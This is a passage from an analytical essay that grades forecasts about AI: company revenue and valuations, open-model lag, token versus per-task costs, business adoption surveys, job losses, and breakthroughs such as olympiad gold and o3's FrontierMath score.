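Anthropic had already reached $65 billion by the end of July, five months before the scenario's date. If "the leading company" means OpenAI, which the AI Futures Project used when it graded the 2025 prediction, reality is slightly behind the scenario. The scenario doesn't specify whether "leading" refers to technology or revenue, because its fictional company leads in both.

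The companies also calculate these figures differently. Anthropic scales up 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscriptions, whereas OpenAI combines active subscriptions with a projection from recent usage. The figures may differ further because a company can report sales gross (everything customers pay) or net (after partners take their share). These differences are unlikely to explain a $31 billion gap, but they could move a company's figure from $50 billion to $55 billion.

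Anthropic's valuation depends on which shares one counts. When the stock reached $122 on December 3, CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put the company at roughly $1.63 trillion, while ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it at almost $2.2 trillion. The higher figure matches a count that includes employees' stock options and restricted shares. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* used that count to value the company at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, at a price of $97.17. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion.

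Nobody had reached a valuation of $2.5 trillion by early December. To get there, Anthropic's share price would have to rise another 14% on the broader count, or 53% on the narrower one. A 14% rise by the end of the month is quite possible, given that the stock fell from $115 to below $74 in its first week. The outcome of a one-year valuation forecast therefore depends partly on investor sentiment on a single day.

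The scenario mainly overestimated how much investors would pay for each dollar of revenue. Its two markers imply a valuation of 45 times annualized revenue. OpenAI is valued at 25 times, and Anthropic at 20 or 27 times, depending on the share count. At 45 times revenue, Anthropic would have been worth about $3.6 trillion, as much as Nvidia was on the day Anthropic went public.

### The companies' own forecasts

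AI companies know their orders and prices better than outsiders do, but they have also made large forecasting errors. PitchBook (2026) cites an October 2025 Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic aimed to nearly triple its annualized revenue in 2026. OpenAI had about $20 billion of the three companies' $30.4 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, so Anthropic can't have had much more than $10 billion. Tripling that gives about $31 billion at most, less than half of Anthropic's annualized revenue by the end of July. In the spring, its quarterly revenue more than doubled from the previous quarter.

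Such errors are expensive because AI companies must commit to computing power years in advance. They can't serve all their customers if they order too little, and they must pay for capacity they don't need if they order too much. Anthropic's November filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which $70.7 billion falls due by September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The company also warned investors that its growth rate could decline.

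OpenAI's forecast for the end of 2026, by contrast, was too high. An unnamed source told the Wall Street Journal that November's $50 billion was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. The Journal attributed much of the shortfall to a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2. The outside forecaster FutureSearch (2026) had also expected more, estimating $63 billion to $68 billion for the end of the year. Revenue would have to rise by at least 25% in December to reach that range.

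OpenAI is nevertheless likely to beat its older projection for 2026, which implied revenue of about $30 billion for the calendar year (2.3 times $13 billion). Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If fourth-quarter revenue is about $12.5 billion, the last three quarters alone will total roughly $29 billion.

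In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both hit their revenue goals for the year. The prediction will probably come true if judged against OpenAI's 2025 projection, but probably not if judged against its internal outlook for the fourth quarter. The fairer test is the goal that existed when Lee made the prediction, since companies often raise their targets after a good summer.

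Cotra's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. Anthropic's October figure and OpenAI's November figure add up to $131 billion without xAI, which SpaceX bought in February. So her median was probably too low for the second year in a row, but this time her range allowed for much higher revenue. She described her forecast as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion.

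### Who else would catch up?

Forecasters have also predicted how soon other developers would match the leading companies' models. The longest record of such predictions is State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists 69 graded predictions made since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. An investor publishes the report, which makes a handful of predictions each year and grades them itself the next year.

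It is hard to judge skill from a hit rate of 48%, because the predictions come without probabilities and some were much bolder than others. For example, the incorrect prediction that a real-time generative game would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch was bolder than the correct prediction that "NVIDIA does not end up completing its acquisition of Arm".

The grading is sometimes generous. In 2021 the report predicted that small image-recognition models would match the record score of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It graded this a hit because of a Google model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, which meets neither condition. Only two of the ten predictions from 2025 count as hits and five count as partial, so either the grading has become stricter or the predictions were worse.

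One of the report's best predictions, made in 2024, was that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning benchmarks within a year. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, did so on two mathematics benchmarks and on SWE-bench Verified. The prediction was easier because o1 was a fixed target. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, so an open model could beat o1 and still be well behind the best closed model.

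Two of the 2025 predictions on this subject are also hits, but the evidence for them is weaker. The report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard, and in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's ranking for web development. The report acknowledges that this was a lead on only one kind of task. It also predicted that a major lab would return to releasing frontier models openly to win over the US administration. It cites open models released by Poolside and Nvidia and a promise from Reflection to release one, but these don't show the companies' motive. It is also doubtful that Poolside counts as a major lab.

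The report's predictions about money have been both too low and too high. In 2022 it predicted that a big technology company would invest more than $1 billion in an AI lab, and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI. But it also predicted that the chip-equipment maker ASML would be worth $500 billion, and ASML was worth about $165 billion. It predicted that a major retailer would make 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that advertisers would spend $5 billion on reaching them, but in 2026 there was no evidence of either. Forecasts seem to commonly underestimate the leading AI labs, but not everything connected with AI.

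Some predictions missed only because they were early. In 2021 the report predicted that Anthropic would publish research good enough to establish itself as a third major force in the field. A year later the report marked this prediction as a miss, with the comment "Not yet".

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually express open models' lag behind closed models in months. They take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first scored as high. Estimates from a single benchmark are erratic, so Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, is better suited.

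*AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2026 the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues regraded the scenario in August, the gap on Epoch AI's index was about four months. They considered the prediction basically right. They suspected that the index understated the gap, because a four-month gap would have meant that China already had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which they doubted.

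This compares Chinese models with American ones, which is not quite the same as comparing open models with closed ones. Many leading open models are Chinese, but American companies such as Nvidia also release open models.

The difference between a four-month and a six-month lag is small on the index. Cotra put the growth of the top score at 15.5 points a year, so four months correspond to about 5 points and six months to about 8. A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. If they started improving twice as fast while the gap stayed at 5 points, the lag would shrink from four months to two, although open models would be no closer in ability. A forecast that open models will "close the gap" should therefore specify whether the gap is measured in points or months.

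It should also specify which closed models count. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to vetted organizations, so an open model may be close to the best model the public can buy but much further from the best that exists.

### Did AI get cheaper?

Developers usually pay for AI models by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. Customers, however, want finished work. If an agent tries a task repeatedly until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the expected cost is

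$$\text{cost per completed task} = \frac{p \times n}{s},$$

where *p* is the price per token, *n* is the number of tokens per attempt and *s* is the chance of success. A forecast of lower token prices concerns only *p*. Models that reason at length before answering, and agents that work for hours, increase *n*.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

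| | Last year's agent | This year's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per completed task | $1.00 | $1.25 |

The price per token fell by 80%, but the cost of a completed task rose by 25%. Someone who predicted that AI would get much cheaper was right about tokens but wrong about completed tasks.

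The result changes again if a person has to check each attempt, at a cost of $5 per check. The old agent then costs $5.50 per attempt and $11 per completed task, while the new one costs $6 and $7.50. The new agent is about a third cheaper per completed task because it needs fewer checks. For work that needs human review, reliability can matter far more than token prices.

Google's Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH when it wrote one solution per problem and 50.3% when it wrote 64. If all solutions were equally long, each correct answer cost about 43 times as much with 64 solutions, at the same price per token. Anyone forecasting the cost of a correct answer would have needed to specify which of the two scores they assumed.

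Forecasts of cheap AI and of expensive AI can both come true. *AI 2027* predicted that the best agents would cost hundreds of dollars a month in 2025, and the AI Futures Project later graded the passage containing this prediction as broadly accurate. In 2026 OpenAI cut its prices aggressively, and in November Anthropic released a cheaper version of its Fable model while some companies were cutting their AI spending.

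Cotra avoided part of this problem in her predictions of which tasks AI could do by the end of 2026. She noted that a precise prediction would need a maximum budget, but thought the exact amount would seldom matter because AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic cost or can do it far more cheaply than a person. For unclear cases, she set the maximum at about what a human would charge.

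Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in a quarter when it was competing on price. If its average price had fallen by 40%, usage would have had to grow to about 2.5 times its earlier level to produce that result. A forecaster who correctly predicted the price cuts but expected usage to stay the same would have predicted a sharp fall in revenue.

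## How well have adoption and job losses been forecast?

Businesses have predicted their own use of AI fairly well, usually to within a couple of percentage points. Most forecasts about jobs cannot be checked yet, and the few that can mostly predicted more change than occurred.

### Firms' forecasts of their own AI use

The best record comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the bureau contacts about 200,000 firms from a sample of 1.2 million, and about 20,000 answered each round in late 2025. Since September 2023 the bureau has asked firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it within six months. Each answer to the second question is a forecast that the bureau can check six months later by asking the first question again.

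*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) contains the first of these forecasts. At the end of February 2024, 5.4% of firms used AI, and firms' answers implied that 6.6% would by early autumn. The actual figure for the third quarter was 5.9%, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs: Just 6.1% of American Companies Using AI*. The table adds three later forecasts.

| When firms answered | Using AI then | Expected in six months | Actual | Firms' error | Error of "no change" |
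|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 0.7 too high | 0.5 too low |
| Early 2025 | 7.4% | about 9% | 9.2% | 0.2 too low | 1.8 too low |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 22% | 21.1% | 0.9 too high | 3.1 too low |
| March 2026 | just under 19% | 22.3% | 23.8% | 1.5 too low | about 5 too low |

The early 2025 expectation comes from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and the actual use that year from Fortune (2025). The expectations in the last two rows come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) and Fortune (2026). The outcomes for those rows come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's copy of the Census figures. I averaged its readings from mid-May to late July for the third row and used September's for the fourth.

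In 2024, a forecast of no change would have been slightly more accurate than firms' own expectations. Since then, firms' expectations have been much more accurate than a no-change forecast, and also more accurate than extending the recent trend. AI use rose by 0.2 percentage points in the last quarter of 2024, and continuing at that pace would have given about 6.5% by mid-2025, far below the actual 9.2%. In March 2026, extending the pace since November would have given a forecast of 21.5% for September, which was further from the actual figure than the 22.3% firms expected.

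Firms have an advantage over outside forecasters because they are predicting their own purchases. A manager who expects to use AI within six months may already have the budget, and can make the forecast come true. This may be why firms anticipated the acceleration in AI use. According to the Economic Innovation Group, the share expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, but actual use kept to its old trend until the beginning of 2025. However, Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the data on actual use and found that the slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around late August 2024. If actual use accelerated then, expectations did not rise ahead of it. Poleg calls the fit exploratory because he estimated the date of the break from the data.

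Highfill and Samuels' *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compared expected and actual use over the whole survey and found that adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then faster, and recently close to expectations. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that the average error was within 2 percentage points, though accuracy varied greatly by industry. A 2-point error is proportionally much larger when 5% of firms use AI than when 24% do.

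The earliest part of this record is uncertain. TechInformed, citing the same paper, reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected use to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. The 14% figure is hard to reconcile with Bonney and colleagues' figures, which show use rising from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% at the end of February 2024, an increase of 46%.

### When the question changes

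Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". An accounting firm that used a chatbot only to draft emails would have answered no. On November 17, the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the same firm should now answer yes. The national share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17.3%. No single correction factor can join the two series, because the jump varied by industry. Allen puts it at 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing.

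The new wording made one round of forecasts impossible to check. In the last results under the old question, about 10% of firms used AI and 14% expected to within six months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). When those six months ended in spring 2026, the bureau was using the new question, and 19% or 20% of firms reported using AI. Comparing that result with the 14% forecast would suggest that firms had badly underestimated their own use, but most of the difference could be due to the wording.

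The old series also produced a false alarm in the summer of 2025, when Sherwood News reported that AI use among firms with more than 250 employees had fallen from 15% in early June to 9% in August. The share expecting to use it had also dropped, from 19% to 14%. But only about 2% of responding firms are that large, or some 440 of the 20,000 in each round, so a single reading could easily be off by 3 points in either direction. Comparing a low reading with the highest one exaggerates the decline further. A year later, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) recalculated the averages under the new wording and found that large firms' use had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October.

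While doing this, Willison discovered that the bureau had just changed the question again. Since October 19, 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" because of an executive order. The national share was 24.6% in the last round before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, so respondents seem to have understood the new wording. The health care share fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had risen by almost as much in the previous round.

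### A longer test in Canada

Statistics Canada asks businesses about the next twelve months, and these forecasts have been less accurate than the six-month ones. The agency's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) and *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) give two forecasts and their outcomes.

| When businesses answered | Latest known use | Planned for the next 12 months | Use reported the following spring |
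|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 6.1% | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| Summer 2025 | 12.2% | 14.5% | 19.2% |

Canadian businesses predicted 74% of the actual increase in AI use in their first forecast and only 33% in their second. Some industries were much further off. In finance and insurance, 17.9% of businesses planned to use AI in the year after summer 2024, but 30.6% reported using it by the following spring.

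Undecided businesses could explain the second miss. In summer 2025, 18.9% said they were uncertain. If all of the 14.5% that planned to use AI did so, along with a quarter of the uncertain ones, the total would be 19.2%, exactly what Statistics Canada found. The actual proportions surely differed, but the 14.5% figure counts only businesses that answered yes and leaves out those with a 30% or 40% chance of using AI. The US survey has the same weakness, though fewer undecided firms have time to act within its six-month window.

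### What counts as using AI

A forecast that "half of American companies will use AI by December" could be right or wrong depending on the survey. These figures are all from around the end of 2025:

| Survey | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
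| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the largest source of disagreement is whom each survey samples and how it counts them. Most American firms are tiny, but most workers are at large firms, which use AI more. That explains part of the gap, but the figures in the second and fourth rows are both weighted by employment and still differ by 46 points, so much of the gap must have another cause. Allen suggests that Census respondents may think the question is about substantial use, and that executives answering the Survey of Business Uncertainty may feel pressure to say their companies use AI.

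The Census figure is the most useful for checking forecasts about the number of firms, because the sample resembles the population of businesses. It is of little use for estimating the number of people affected, because a bakery with three employees and a bank with 100,000 each count once.

### Predictions about agents

Research firms such as Forrester, Gartner and Deloitte also publish predictions about companies' use of AI. They sell advice on the subject, so they benefit if clients think it is urgent and difficult.

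Forrester at least checks its predictions. For 2025 it predicted that three out of four companies that tried to build ambitious agent systems on their own would fail. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* grades this as a hit, but on weak evidence. It cites an MIT report that 95% of organizations investing in generative AI were getting no return, and estimates that agents were "in the same ballpark". A figure for all generative AI doesn't show how many companies failed at building their own agents, or that buying agents from a vendor works better. Forrester also observes that most agents in use run on vendors' platforms, but that could be true whether 50% or 90% of the companies that tried to build their own failed.

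In the same review, Forrester admits some clear misses. It expected AI to push many more chief data officers into the IT department, but survey data showed the share in IT falling. That prediction was easier to grade because Forrester could compare answers to the same survey question from two different years.

Predictions about AI agents are easier to judge if they specify whether companies will try agents, deploy them widely or profit from them. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey, as relayed by the software vendor Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI of some kind, but only 37% reported that AI had increased their organization's operating profit. At organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the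 share at smaller ones stayed at 22%. By this measure, a 2025 prediction that agents would spread quickly held only for the larger organizations.

Small businesses show a similar gap. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the 2,473 owners surveyed by Goldman Sachs used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training program and are not typical, since fewer than a quarter of small firms in the Census survey use AI.

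### Why revenue can grow faster than adoption

ChatGPT neared one billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had planned. Yet over roughly the same period, AI companies' revenue grew much faster than most forecasters expected.

The two results are compatible because revenue is the number of customers multiplied by the average amount each one spends. Suppose a software firm with ten programmers switches from a chatbot that costs $30 a month per programmer to a coding agent that costs $500. Its monthly bill rises from $300 to $5,000, but it reports using AI in the Census survey both before and after the switch.

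Something like this seems to have happened on a large scale. Between the end of December 2025 and the start of November 2026, the share of US firms using AI rose from 17.7% to 25.0%, a factor of 1.4. Over nearly the same period, the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30.4 billion to $131 billion, a factor of about 4.3, even though the later figure excludes xAI. If all the revenue came from firms like those in the survey, the average firm using AI would be spending about three times as much as before. This is only a rough estimate, because consumers and foreign companies also pay for AI.

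Existing users had plenty of room to use AI more. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% used it daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of firms that had adopted AI used it for just a few business functions. It argues that depth of use is becoming more important to track than the number of users.

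Allen raises the possibility that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could alone justify the industry's investments. If so, a forecast of AI revenue based on the adoption rate would be badly wrong, because the customers who matter most would already have adopted AI.

### Job losses

In the most famous job forecast, Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, so it is not due until 2030. There is even less evidence so far for judging a more modest forecast from a survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Executives in the survey expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the three years to around the start of 2029, or seven jobs at a firm of 1,000 people. But employees expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5% over the same period.

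Nine in ten of the executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the previous three years, so they are predicting effects that most of them have not yet seen.

Canadian data again come closer to a one-year test. In summer 2024, 11.1% of businesses that planned to use AI expected it to increase their employment, and 9.4% expected a decrease. The following spring, 4.3% of businesses that had used AI reported an increase and 6.3% a decrease. These are not exactly the same businesses, but the forecasts overstated both increases and decreases, especially increases. By summer 2025, expectations were more pessimistic, with 12.2% expecting a decrease and 7.3% an increase.

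American firms report even less change. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, cites a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26 in which about 96% of firms using AI said it had not changed their total employment over six months. The rest were evenly split between increases and decreases. In Goldman Sachs' survey of small-business owners, 84% of those using AI reported no change, 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added positions.

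These surveys could miss much of AI's effect on employment. A count of firms treats a large employer's cuts the same as a small shop's. The bigger problem is that firms can reduce employment without dismissing anyone. A company that would have grown from ten people to twelve, but used AI and stayed at ten, may well report "no change". Some evidence suggests this is common. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small businesses were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off, and that six in ten AI users said they produced more work without adding staff.

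If firms mainly cut back on hiring, young people looking for their first job should be affected first. Evidence from 2026 partly supports this. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers, but studies have found no general rise in graduate unemployment. Both findings can be true because only some graduates enter those occupations, and those who can't find a job there may find one elsewhere. Forecasts of a general employment crisis among graduates have not come true so far, but narrower forecasts about junior programmers and similar jobs look more accurate.

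Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Many of the exposed jobs are at technology companies, which might have cut junior hiring anyway as the economy changed. Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (November 2025) described a growing body of research finding that AI was not to blame for the weak job market. It also reported a Goldman Sachs survey of the bank's own investment bankers, who said that 11% of client companies were using AI to reduce headcount and 47% were using it to raise revenue and productivity. The article forecast that any job losses would come as "a slow drip over the next decade".

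One forecast on junior hiring comes due at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies would have a year of experience or less. The share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023, but had fallen to 7% by the time the panel answered in late 2025. The median expert expected it to stay close to 7% through 2040. Some panelists attributed the low share to AI and others to the wider economy, and an accurate forecast would not show which explanation is right. The share could also stay the same while the number of junior hires falls, if companies hire fewer people at every level.

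Firms' stated intentions are not a reliable guide to job losses either. Highfill and Samuels compared businesses' reasons for adopting AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. According to TechInformed, industries where more adopters wanted to automate workers' tasks did not show a statistically significant relative decline in labor's contribution to growth. The data was coarse and the AI much weaker than today's, so this doesn't rule out larger effects now. But it is a reason to give less weight to firms' plans to automate than to their forecasts of AI use, which have been quite accurate.

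### Public concern

Some respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey thought that job losses would make AI a major political issue within the year. On the question about the country's most important problem, described in the first section, the median forecast was 2% and the result was about 0.6%. The predicted increase was about seven times the actual one.

The few who forecast more than 5% were furthest off. Epoch AI found that some of them had expected attention to surge because of AI's effects on the job market and growing worries about its safety. The median may reflect less thought, since Epoch AI suspects that many people simply picked a round number such as 1% or 2%, assuming that concern would grow but remain small.

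The question was also a demanding test of concern about AI, because each person's answer depends on what else is going wrong. Someone who is quite worried about AI but more worried about prices is counted the same as someone who never thinks about AI.

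## Why are breakthroughs harder to forecast than gradual spread?

Breakthroughs are harder to forecast than gradual spread because both their date and their size are uncertain. By contrast, most of the firms that will use AI next year already use it, and many of the others have budgeted for it. There are exceptions, since forecasters badly underestimated AI revenue, which depends on how widely AI is used, and some specialists thought an apparent breakthrough fairly likely years before it happened.

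### Why next year's adoption is the easy part

A firm that has trained its staff on a tool and signed a contract for it will usually still be using it a year later. Firms often know when they are about to adopt a tool, which may be why American businesses predicted their own AI use so well. A forecaster can therefore start from today's level of use and estimate only how many firms will start and how many will stop.

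The usual model of this process is the logistic curve:

$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *A* is the share of firms using the technology at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling that the share eventually approaches, *r* sets the speed, and *t*₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. At any moment, adoption grows at the rate

$$rA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right).$$

Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow again at the end because few potential users are left. While *A* is far below *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the ceiling has little effect on growth.

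Suppose 7% of firms used a tool last year and 10% use it now (the numbers are invented). An adoption curve that levels off at 40% and one that levels off at 90% can both pass exactly through these two points.

| Ceiling | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.8% | 30% | 39% |
| 90% | 14.1% | 42% | 78% |

The curves differ by 0.3 percentage points after one year, which few surveys could detect, and by 39 points after ten. The forecaster can't work out the ceiling until growth starts to slow, because both curves fit the existing data and next year's result probably won't settle which is right.

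A small measurement error affects the one-year forecast more than the ceiling does. If last year's true figure was 6.5% instead of 7%, the forecast with the 90% ceiling rises from 14.1% to 15%. That increase of 0.9 percentage points is about three times the difference between the two curves.

The logistic curve also assumes that the product stays the same. A breakthrough that makes the product much better can raise both the speed and the ceiling of adoption, and so make a forecast of spread wrong. Something like this probably happened to AI revenue in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough for many more customers.

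### What a median can hide

If breakthroughs in a field arrive at random, once every four and a half years on average, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 20%. A year without a breakthrough doesn't make one more likely the next year, so forecasters can't use the time since the last breakthrough to predict the next. The exact date of a breakthrough can also determine whether a forecast looks good, as it did when Google released Minerva on the day the forecasting question resolved.

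Now take an invented index of AI ability that has no ceiling. If the trend continues, next year's value will be around 60, with a standard deviation of 5. There is also a 20% chance of a breakthrough, in which case the value will be around 90 with the same spread. The full forecast is a mixture of two bell curves:

$$0.8 \times N(60, 5) + 0.2 \times N(90, 5)$$

where *N* is a normal distribution with the given center and standard deviation.

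The mean is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66. The median is the value with half of the total probability below it. The lower curve holds 80% of the probability, so the median is at that curve's 62.5th percentile (0.5/0.8), which is about 62. The 90th percentile is 90, because the whole lower curve and half of the upper one lie below it.

Someone who publishes only the median of 62 seems to expect a normal year, even though they see a one-in-five chance of a value near 90. The median hides that higher value, which may have the most important consequences. Adding the mixture's standard deviation of 13 does not fix this. A bell curve with that spread, centered on 66, would put a 24% chance on a value between 70 and 80. The actual chance is about 2%, because that range is too high for a normal year and too low for a breakthrough.

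The median also responds strangely when the forecaster changes their mind about the breakthrough:

| Chance of a breakthrough | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| 10% | 61 | 63 | 77 |
| 20% | 62 | 66 | 90 |
| 40% | 65 | 72 | 93 |
| 60% | 85 | 78 | 95 |

Raising the probability of a breakthrough from 0% to 40% raises the median forecast by only 5 points, while raising it from 40% to 60% adds another 20. Two forecasters with medians of 61 and 65 may therefore disagree more about the probability of a breakthrough than two with medians of 65 and 85.

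Track records are slow to settle disagreements about how likely a breakthrough is. If the chance is 20% each year, a forecaster who ignores breakthroughs has about one chance in three of going five years without one (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and will look well calibrated until one happens and their forecast is far off.

### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition in which the world's best school students try to solve six hard problems. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These three-year forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

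We can't conclude from one event that 2.3% was unreasonable, because about one in 43 events with that probability should happen. But the olympiad was one of four AI questions on which progress was faster than the tournament's participants expected. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had already disagreed about the same event. In his early 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put his probability of a gold medal by 2025 at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano gave perhaps a 20% chance to a silver or bronze medal, and 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests.

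He had never worked in the field and wrote that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested much in getting computers to prove theorems, so the result depended heavily on whether a well-funded team would try, which a forecaster can't predict from past scores.

Christiano also calculated how much credit each of them should get. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit of evidence in his favor, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had (log₂ 2 = 1). If it did not, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano would therefore need about eight such wins to make up for one loss. Most of the time no breakthrough happens and the scores hardly separate the forecasters, which is another reason it takes so long to find out who is good at forecasting breakthroughs.

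Yudkowsky won the bet, though he had also thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a very abrupt takeoff in AI abilities from 30% to 50%.

People who forecast closer to the date were much less surprised. By April 2024, one system had solved 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems on a benchmark where gold medalists average 25.9. In July 2024 AI reached silver-medal standard, and a prediction market on the bet rose to about 69%. Someone who gave 69% then, a year before the event, would have had a Brier score of 0.10. The forecast was easier by that point because only the step from silver to gold remained, whereas forecasters in 2022 had to predict a possible breakthrough with no trend to go on.

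### How o3 changed the forecasts for 2025

About three weeks into AI Digest's survey for 2025, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best known FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The 24% was an estimate by Binksmith and colleagues, who were unsure how much OpenAI had spent to get the result. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions.

Since some people answered before the announcement and others afterwards, the survey works as a rough natural experiment.

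| When people answered | Best score at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | below 24% | 40.7% |
| After o3 | 24% | at least 40% | 40.7% |

The first median must be below 24% because o3's score exceeded it. The later group's median must have been at least 40%, because the overall median was 40% and the median of two combined groups lies between their separate medians.

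The typical early respondent expected less than 57% of the gain that followed (22 of 38.7 points), while the typical later respondent expected at least 96% of the remaining gain (16 of 16.7 points). The later group may have included more careful forecasters, but the main difference is that they knew about o3. More than half of the gain between the survey's opening and the end of 2025 came from the o3 announcement, which later respondents could take as their starting point.

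On other benchmarks, o3 raised the starting score less. The best RE-Bench score rose only from 0.60 to 0.61, but respondents still became more optimistic about RE-Bench after the announcement, apparently because they treated o3 as evidence about AI progress in general.

### Could specialists see it coming?

One objection to calling o3 a breakthrough is that reasoning models continued earlier work. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to produce chains that lead to correct answers. Researchers had published chain-of-thought prompting by 2022, Minerva's results had shown how much repeated attempts could help, and OpenAI had already released the reasoning model o1-preview. According to the survey's background material, o1-preview would probably beat the listed 2% with more trials, because it solved a few problems more reliably than other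 models did.

A well-informed respondent could have expected reasoning models to improve FrontierMath scores, but predicting that a model would reach 24% before the new year was much harder. Even Ajeya Cotra, one of the survey's best forecasters, underestimated the score when she answered shortly before the announcement. Knowing the direction of research helps predict whether something will happen, but helps much less in predicting when and by how much.

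The olympiad bet gives the objection a little more support. A commenter wrote in 2022 that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above Yudkowsky's 16%, even without inside knowledge of particular projects. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. Neither had survey data. Later that year, the tournament's AI experts put the probability at 8.6%.

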